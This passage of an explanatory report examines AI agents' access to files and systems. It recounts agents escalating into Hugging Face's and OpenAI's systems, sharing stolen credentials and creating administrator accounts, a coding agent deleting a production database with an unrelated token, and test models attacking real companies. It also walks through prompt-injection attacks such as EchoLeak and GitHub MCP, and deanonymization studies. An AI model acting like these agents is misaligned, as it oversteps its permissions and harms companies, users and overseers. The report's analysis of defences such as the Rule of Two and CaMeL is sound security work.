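| 8–9 | The rebuilt package store | The public internet | The store had a flaw that its developer didn't know about |
| 10 | The internet | 14 Hugging Face user credentials that allowed writing | The credentials were exposed in a public dataset |
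| 11–13 | Those user credentials | A production credential, then 41 production workers (machines that process users' datasets) | Hugging Face's systems handled specially made datasets unsafely |
| 11–12 | Control of a worker | Administrator-level access to groups of production machines | The worker's own account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to them |
| 11–12 | Access to production systems | A key to the company's private network and a key to its code | Both keys were among the stored secrets that this access reached |
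| 12–13 | The two keys | Four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded | Both keys were genuine, so the checks accepted them |

The agents went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several groups in under 13 hours. Two rows in the table depend mainly on software flaws. In the others, the agents found a credential that worked or used one they already had. Fixing every flaw would have made this attack much harder to start, but if the company left its credentials where they were, an attacker who got in some other way could still have gained much more access.

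The last row shows a link that needs two credentials. Hugging Face had put its code behind its private network so that a stolen code key wouldn't be enough to get in. But the key to the network was accessible from the same production systems, so the second barrier added less protection than it seemed to.

Agents also shared the credentials they found. The agent that discovered the 14 user credentials posted them on the message board, and other agents posted production credentials there. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

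Not every credential led to further access. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained the temporary credentials of one worker machine, which let it read information about that machine. Hugging Face's system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets because the credentials had narrow permissions.

Agents also gained access to OpenAI's own systems, though this didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used it to make themselves administrators. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets storage, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. These accounts lend some support to the 1976 theorem's assumption that subjects can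 keep creating new subjects.

OpenAI links the behaviour to tasks the agents couldn't finish. No model has solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The people who built the dataset suspect that some of the tasks are impossible, but these figures don't prove it. Agents also used the board more when they were allowed to work longer, and they presumably work longer on hard tasks, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate.

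### A token for domain names

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when a credential didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

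To do this it needed a token for Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domain names. It also gave full control of Railway's interface, including the power to delete volumes, and he says Railway didn't warn him of this when he created it. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. The data was later recovered.

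This chain has only one step, but the permission list would still have been misleading. It would have omitted the token, which was stored in a file, and anyone who did notice the token would have judged it by its purpose and wrongly assumed it could only change domain names.

Crane has a motive to blame Railway and Cursor, since his own company kept a powerful token in an ordinary file. But Railway's chief executive replied publicly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which supports Crane on the main point. I put less weight on the agent's written "confession", which the headlines focused on, because the agent wrote it only after Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. In it, the agent cites a rule in its instructions against running destructive commands without a request, but the token would have worked whether or not the agent followed that rule.

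### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents that the company found when it reviewed its own transcripts that month. In the exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the exercises knew about.

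In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Claude had intended the package for the exercise's fictional company, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise and that Claude hadn't known existed. The company's scanner ran Claude's package because it routinely installed new packages from PyPI to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

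In another exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so it treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September 2026, when it disclosed the fourth incident described in the previous section. It now also attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence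 in ways that favour carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

The new explanation is based partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to interpret the results as coming from a real system.

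If a false belief had been the main cause, better evidence should have changed the model's behaviour, but it mostly didn't for Mythos 5. The correction also went against Anthropic's interest. Opus 4.7 was different. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might have prevented much of the harm in its case. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

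The operational failure still mattered, because the misconfiguration made it possible for all these models to reach outside systems. The faults in their reasoning help explain why they did so. Fixing either problem might have prevented the incidents.

### Tests with the safeguards off

These cases may be a poor guide to how everyday agents behave. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did their worst damage in cybersecurity tests, where the models had been told to attack something and the companies had deliberately switched off safeguards that customers get. A scientist who asks an agent for a summary hasn't told it to attack anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in how AI companies and their suppliers run such tests, not in frontier models escaping. Anthropic also thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

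The best evidence for the objection comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate for the same model could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, compared with the plainer setup it uses for research models.

The result is preliminary, though, and OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" by this much, not that it usually does. The conditions are also a little unclear, because OpenAI's summary attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup, while a later passage attributes it to Codex, its coding product. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate either, and a 100-fold fall means little without one. If agents did this in one of every ten blocked tasks under research settings, they would still do it in one of every thousand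 under production settings. An organisation whose agents hit 5,000 such obstacles a year could then expect about five cases.

Other safeguards appear to help, but some would have missed incidents. Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts and found that its classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked all three main incidents, while those for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also classified the environment as simulated.

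Better-run tests wouldn't remove the problem either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Nothing was misconfigured, although the model was again running without cyber safeguards.

The May cases answer half of the objection, because those agents had ordinary tasks, filling in a spreadsheet and finding a protein file, and nobody had told them to attack anything. They still tried to get around the network controls, left requests for other agents and used a stranger's token. But they were in training, without the production settings that OpenAI says make a big difference, so these cases don't show how a customer's agent would behave. The May agents also did far less damage than the agents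 in July. The PocketOS deletion partly answers the other half, because it involved Cursor, a commercial product that a company was using for routine work. But it is a single case, and nobody knows how many agents met a similar obstacle that week and reported it instead.

I think the objection refutes any claim that an ordinary assistant is likely to do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but it is a much less convincing reason to ignore credentials left in files. In the May cases and at PocketOS, the agent was blocked partway through an ordinary task and looked for another way to finish it. Agents in a laboratory will often be blocked, because files go missing and passwords expire. An agent that can already read 2,000,000 files has many places to look for another password.

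## What combined data reveals

Even without finding another password, an agent can learn things nobody gave it permission to know by combining files it can already read. Suppose the invented laboratory runs a clinical study and keeps three files. The first gives a diagnosis for each participant code, without names. The second gives the code and time of each appointment. The third is the reception desk's calendar, which gives a name for each time. An administrator who checks the files one at a time won't find a name next to a diagnosis in any of them. An agent that can read all three can match codes to times and times to names, and so learn the diagnosis of everyone in the study.

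Aggregation is the combining of separately harmless records to reveal something sensitive. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes it from inference, in which a single response is enough to deduce a fact it doesn't state. According to the survey, controls that check one step at a time are least effective against aggregation. File permissions are one such control, because they don't depend on what the agent has already read.

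*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm "compositional" when it meets three conditions: each step is lawful on its own, the harm requires every step, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting in which a person shared it, with a real effect on that person. For example, someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. A reviewer could correctly approve each step in such a chain.

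Dividing the work among several agents doesn't solve this. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes scenarios in which no agent's data reveals the secret but the agents' combined answers do. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that capping how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own confidential data does not cap how much a chain of agents reveals. If the laboratory gave each of its three files to a different agent, whoever collected the three answers would still have the diagnoses.

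### Arithmetic on permitted answers

A payroll system might refuse to show any individual's salary but allow averages over groups of five or more. Someone asks for the average over ten people, then over nine of the same ten. Both groups are large enough, so the system answers both. The tenth salary is

x = 10 × A₁₀ − 9 × A₉

where A₁₀ and A₉ are the two averages. If they are $52,000 and $50,000, the tenth person earns $520,000 − $450,000 = $70,000. Nobody has to plan this. The two averages could be in consecutive monthly reports, with one person having left in between.

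Rounding helps a little. If the system rounds each average to the nearest $1,000, the calculated salary could be off by as much as $9,500. But Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that small errors in the answers often don't protect everyone.

The model is a database of n people with one yes-or-no secret each, such as whether the person has a certain illness. A query is a request for the number of people in any chosen group who have the illness. The system's answer can be wrong by up to E.

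Suppose first that an attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker then looks for any list of n guesses that fits all the answers to within E. Such a list is wrong about at most 4E people, for the following reason:

1. Take everyone who has the illness but whom the list marks as healthy. Call this group G.
2. The system's answer for G is within E of the true count, which is the size of G.
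3. It is also within E of the list's count for G, which is zero.
4. So G contains at most 2E people. The same argument covers healthy people whom the list marks as ill, which makes 4E in all.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker would get at least 960 right. But 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, too many for any computer to query, so the other result is the one that matters in practice. If the errors are well below the square root of n, the attacker can recover nearly the whole database by querying randomly chosen groups. The number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than n, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers accurate to within a handful of people would expose almost everyone's data. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of the principle: "Giving overly accurate answers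 to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

A person typing questions would give up long before asking enough to reconstruct a database, but an agent that sends ten queries a second could send a million in about 28 hours. This is a good reason to limit the number of queries. However, the attacker has to be able to choose arbitrary groups, and many databases only let users filter by things like department or age band. None of the incidents described so far involved an agent reconstructing a database in this way.

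### Half of a postal area

Removing names from records protects people less than it seems to, because postal area, birth date and sex can together identify someone. In a postal area of 40,000 people, eighty years of birth dates give 29,200 possible dates. Combined with two sexes, that makes 58,400 combinations, or an average of about 0.68 people per combination.

In a postal area with 40,000 residents and 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date, some people share a combination by chance. If birth dates are spread evenly, the probability that none of the other 39,999 residents shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)³⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 50%. Roughly another third of residents share theirs with exactly one other person. Anyone with a list of names and birth dates could therefore identify about half the residents from records that contain only a postal area, a sex and a birth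 date, and could narrow most of the rest to two people. The share who can be identified is probably a bit lower in practice, because real ages aren't evenly spread.

People are easier to single out in smaller areas. For an area of 8,000 people, the same calculation gives 87%. That happens to match the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's well-known estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

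### What commercial databases add

Identifying people in anonymized records requires a list of names to match against, and commercial databases often supply one. The same method works on companies. A laboratory may hide a supplier's identity by calling it "Partner C" in its files, but also record that the supplier has 212 employees, was founded in 1998 and is based in a particular town. Searching a business database for those three facts may well return only one company.

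In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make such matches during ordinary analysis. They generated 60 pairs of small tables, one anonymised and one listing identifiable customers. Each table had ten rows, and only one person appeared in both. They gave the agent a harmless business question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Depending on the type of data, Claude 4.5 linked the person's two rows in 70–80% of cases, o4-mini in 25–50% and GPT-5 in 0–25%. A random pairing of rows would be right one time in 100.

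These rates come from 2025 models, so they are out of date. They may also be higher than in ordinary work, because Ko and colleagues designed the conversations to draw out a guess about identity. Still, the gap between Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that a model could answer the question without matching people. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

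Commercial data also comes with a licence, which may forbid combining the results with other data, using them to identify individuals, or keeping them after the subscription ends. The agent sees a search tool and its description, but the licence is probably a PDF signed by someone in purchasing, and the tool does not block matches that the licence forbids. Putting the terms in the tool's description would help, although the agent may be badly placed to apply a term like "no competing use", which requires judging the laboratory's plans.

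A vendor that logs an agent's searches could learn which compound or takeover target interests the laboratory. The vendor's records can also be old or wrong. An agent that matches a file to someone who has since moved away could attach confidential information to the wrong person.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. An analyst who has seen one client's confidential plans shouldn't advise that client's competitor, even if each client would let the analyst see its own files. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule that a computer can enforce.

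The rule sorts files by company and groups competing companies into classes. A user may open a company's file only if they have already read that company's files, or have read nothing from any company in its class.

Suppose the laboratory does contract testing for two rival battery makers, Northcell and Ampera, and for a hospital. A new agent can start with any client's files. Once it reads Northcell's, the system must refuse it Ampera's, and vice versa, but it can still read the hospital's. No fixed list of permissions can express this rule, because what an agent may read depends on what it has already read, so the system has to record what each agent reads.

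Brewer and Nash attach the access record to the human user, because a user could otherwise read both rivals' files through two different programs. A scientist could do the same by asking one agent about Northcell and a new one about Ampera, so the record has to follow the scientist as well as the agent.

A laboratory can erase an agent's working context at the end of a session, which it can't do with an analyst's memory, so one agent could serve rival clients in separate sessions. This fails if anything carries over between sessions, whether through a saved memory file or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents built. An agent with a permanent memory couldn't serve both battery makers. Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum number of users is the number of companies in the largest class of competitors, so five rival clients would need at least five separate agents.

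Under a second rule, an agent that had read both Northcell's and the hospital's confidential files could not write to either client's folder, because its report for one might contain information from the other. Taken literally, the rule would stop the agent from delivering any work, which is another reason to give each client a separate session.

The wall requires somebody to decide in advance which clients compete, and it does not cover the salary example, where both averages come from the same company. It also exempts "sanitized" data, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash recognise that someone might work backward to the source, but they set that problem aside and assume that the disguise works.

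### How well language models identify people

Recent experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption for text about people. The early ones tested only whether models could infer personal attributes. *SPARC* (2026) recounts that Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could do this from ordinary posts, using 520 real Reddit profiles. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues used a system built on GPT-4 to infer an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 of these inferences and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. However, they judged only whether the posts supported each inference, and had no independent record of the truth.

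*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a system's guesses about age and sex with labels that 208 Reddit users had attached to their own accounts. Using GPT-4o, an older model, the system got age right for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. It typically cited only about 3% of a user's posts as evidence.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found less evidence that models can infer personal traits from text. It compared models' guesses about the demographics of people who wrote social media posts with a baseline of always naming the most common category. Claude got race right 79% of the time, but always answering "White" would also have scored 79%. For gender the figures were 69% and 54%, and for six other attributes Claude did no better than the baseline. The results most likely differ because Khan's users had written an average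 of 450 comments each, while a single post may contain almost no clues. The 88.5% would also be less impressive if most of the 208 users were of the same sex, since always guessing that sex would score well too.

Finding a person's name is harder. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned a publication, and an AI agent with web search identified 6 of those 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people from 33 of the same interviews, as well as 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. For the Hacker News users, they removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify them.

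In the newest experiment, described in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so the right answers were known, and tested 15 model configurations. They also searched for matches in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews.

| Experiment | Material | Correctly named | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 real interviews | 6 (25%) | One more confident match, not confirmed |
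| Lermen and colleagues | 33 real interviews | 9 (27%) | 2 wrong names |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 (67%) | 25 wrong names |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 selected AOL search histories | 10 (25%) | Not known |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% for the best five configurations | 3–11% of confident claims, for six configurations |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 43 (3.4%) | Not known |

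The matches in real interviews and search histories rest on the researchers' own checks, because nobody had a list of the right names.

The last two rows show that the risk of being identified depends heavily on whose text it is. Wen and Li's 822 people had publicised themselves online, and the Hacker News users had posted their own LinkedIn links, so both groups are easier to find than most. The 3.4% is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary set of anonymised interviews, but it comes from a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one might identify more people. A scientist who described an unusual project faces a much higher risk than the average.

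Incorrect names are also harmful because they can lead people to accuse the wrong person. Only 18–45% of the names proposed by Wen and Li's six strongest configurations were correct before filtering. Keeping only the names that the model rated as highly likely raised this to 89–97%.

Standard anonymisation did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose interviewees had already been identified by at least one configuration, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the interviewees, because a job, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify someone. Telling the models not to identify anyone worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it, so the name was in the agent's working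 context.

### "A determined analyst could always do this"

Identifying people by combining data does not require a language model. In 2006, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people. Ko and colleagues repeated their attack with 1,000 users and found that the old method is still nearly as good as GPT-5 when there is plenty of data. Given eight noisy ratings, the old method identified 98–99% of users and GPT-5 identified 99%. GPT-5's advantage appeared when there were only two ratings, where it identified 79% of users and the old method identified 56–60%. Lermen and colleagues also concede that their agents use the same clues a skilled investigator would.

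The price of this work has fallen. The agent in the Hacker News experiment cost between $1 and $4 per person, and Lermen and colleagues write that it did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, though they didn't time any investigators. Du and colleagues claim that their profiling system is 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers, but the cost comparison depends heavily on how much they assume a profiler earns. Wen and Li's best five configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

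Suppose a laboratory holds interviews with 5,000 anonymous participants, and an investigator needs three hours to try to identify each one. Trying them all would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, so nobody would do it without a very good reason. An agent could try them all for $5,000–20,000, at $1–4 each. If only 3.4% of attempts succeeded, the agent would still identify about 170 people, at roughly $30–120 per name. Anyone who holds a named record of someone's illness or debts also has some leverage over that person.

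The objection holds for a single valuable target, because someone willing to pay an investigator for a week didn't need an agent. It fails for the other 4,999 participants, who were protected mainly because nobody would spend three hours on each of them. It also depends on someone having decided to identify people, but the user in Ko and colleagues' experiment had asked only about reviews and spending.

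## How outsiders can use an AI system's access

An outsider who can't access a laboratory's files can sometimes reach them through an agent that can. Computer security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about the computer company Tymshare.

Tymshare's customers shared its computers and its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in a protected folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that folder. The compiler could also write debugging output to a file of the customer's choice. One customer typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced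 the billing records.

The compiler had both its own permission and the customer's. The operating system accepted the compiler's permission regardless of who had asked for the write. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the folder permission.

A narrower permission would have fixed only part of the problem. If the compiler could write only to its statistics file, the billing file would be safe, but a customer could still name the statistics file as the output file and destroy the statistics. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

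### Instructions and data in the same text

Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler's input was a file name from a customer, but a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every file it reads as one stretch of text. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, that models treat all of this text as potential instructions. Programmers could fix a similar weakness that databases once had by checking inputs against a strict format, but ordinary language has no such format.

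Suppose a researcher asks the laboratory's agent to summarise ten delivery notes. A supplier has added a sentence to one note asking for any summary to end with a recipe for lemon cake, and the agent's summary does. The supplier has no account at the laboratory and didn't need a password or a software flaw. This is prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a variant of the confused deputy, because the agent follows the supplier's text using the researcher's authority. A supplier who asked for a private file instead of a recipe could do as much harm as the agent's access allowed.

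An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents have to follow tool documentation, and that an agent may be right to follow an instruction in one bug report to read another. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and how much it changes the task, but the agent often can't tell who wrote it.

Hardy's remedy helps less with AI agents than it did at Tymshare, where the compiler's code would reliably have used each capability for its intended purpose. An agent might hold one capability for the donor database and another for outgoing email, but injected text can influence how the model combines them.

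### An email to Copilot

The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the user one email, an attack it called EchoLeak. The user didn't have to click on anything. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other relevant material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

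The attack exposed any internal files and messages that Copilot had retrieved for the conversation. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its list of sites from which the chat window could load images.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral mention "emergency patches", although Aim Security had reported the flaw about four months before the fix. They also describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to take data from a production AI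 system. The attack did work on a live product, but there is no evidence that anyone except the researchers used it, so that description is a little strong.

### An issue on a public repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on a coding agent. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They posted an issue containing injected instructions on the public repository, where anyone can post one. They then asked Claude Opus 4, connected through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a publicly visible proposed change to the game. The change included the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

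The token covered every repository the user could access, so GitHub accepted the requests. The desktop program asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this by patching its server, because the server's code has no flaw. The company recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session, and sells software that enforces this limit. Parkinson and colleagues note that a fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would also have prevented the attack, though the user's next task might have needed broader access.

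### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Both attacks needed private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names this combination and warns that it can let an attacker steal a user's data. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. There is nothing to steal without private data, and the attacker can't give the agent instructions without outside text. If the agent has no way to send data out, it may still follow the instructions, but the attacker won't receive the data.

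The ways data can leave a system are easy to miss. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but it could leak data through an image in its answer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running a simple command that tests whether another computer responds. Looking up that computer's name was enough to carry secrets out.

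Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The rule is broader than Willison's warning because C includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the rule also covers an injected instruction to delete a file.

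Meta's example is an agent that manages someone's email. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real mail, which removes B, although it then couldn't manage anyone's actual inbox. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C.

Broad access to a file store often gives an agent both private data and untrusted text, even if it never opens a web page. The invented laboratory's 2,000,000 files presumably include personnel records alongside suppliers' PDFs, papers by strangers and saved emails. Under Meta's rule, an agent that can read them all can't send or change anything without approval, which makes the laboratory's automation less useful.

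Meta acknowledges that, even under the rule, a user may approve a harmful action without reading it, and an injected instruction can still put false statements into the agent's answer. Meta counts misinformation as a less serious outcome, but a false summary of a trial could matter a great deal to a laboratory. The rule also doesn't address excess permissions or the agent's own mistakes, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

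### Why the danger lasts for the whole session

Suppose an agent reads the donor database at nine o'clock and the laboratory withdraws the agent's access five minutes later. At ten, the agent reads a web page containing an injected instruction. It can no longer query the database, but the donor records are still in its working context and it can still send them out. The reverse can also happen, with an agent reading an injected instruction in the morning and acting on it when private data arrives in the afternoon.

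Parkinson and colleagues therefore call the three properties "sticky" in their proposal for budgeting an agent's authority. A session keeps every property it has ever had, even after the permission that introduced it has expired. The session ends only when the system discards the agent's context, and any helper agents inherit its properties. The agent can't start a new session for itself, because it could then clear these properties whenever a check blocked it.

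An agent may still switch between permitted combinations. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent regained its connection later, its context would still contain both the private data and the web pages.

Ending the session doesn't stop an attack if the agent has saved the attacker's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which the attacker used a document to plant instructions in the app's memory feature. ChatGPT then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. OpenAI fixed this by checking which web addresses ChatGPT may connect to, which makes it harder to send data out.

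### Labels that travel with data

The Rule of Two treats a session as contaminated even if the agent never uses the private file again. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels the data itself, keeps the labels attached when software copies or combines the data, and checks them before anything leaves. The check runs outside the model, so injected text can't override it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source. A confidentiality label records who may read it. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, anything made from both x and y has the readers

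R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

and counts as trusted only if x and y are both trusted. For example, if Ana and Ben may read the project results, and Ben and Chen may read a partner's file, only Ben may receive a summary of both.

Tracking labels is straightforward in ordinary software, where a programmer can trace which inputs affect an output. But any word a language model writes might depend on anything in its context, so it is safest to assume that it depends on everything there. Each new file the agent reads can then only shrink the set of people who may read its work, and by the end of a long session that set may be empty. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and tries to remove them by estimating which inputs affected an output. In its test on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection attacks, an integrity check using these estimates blocked all 34 attack calls.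 But the estimates can be wrong, so a check that relies on them loses some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids most of this difficulty by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how CaMeL works. Suppose a researcher asks it to find Tuesday's meeting notes and email a summary to Ana.

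1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the files. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them under a name such as "notes". The planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
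4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its sources and permitted readers. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the data and the labels, and allows or denies the call. If Ana may not read the notes, a suitable policy denies the email.

If somebody has planted an instruction in the notes to copy them to an outside address, the notes are not copied, because the program has no step that does this. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can only change the text of the summary.

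The attacker still has some influence. The program would still send a false summary as planned. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a delay, email the director", the notes can determine the outcome. If the program takes Ana's address from the notes, an attacker could substitute another address. Only the policy in step 5 would stop that, and only if someone has already written one.

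### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Pairing the tasks with the goals within each setting gives 949 attack runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a harder arrangement, in which one agent delegates work to several others, and found that running CaMeL inside every agent isn't enough. In their example, a coordinating agent had to summarise job applicants' details from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. The coordinator correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and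 emailed the details to an outsider.

Their revised system, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction channel. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
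| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

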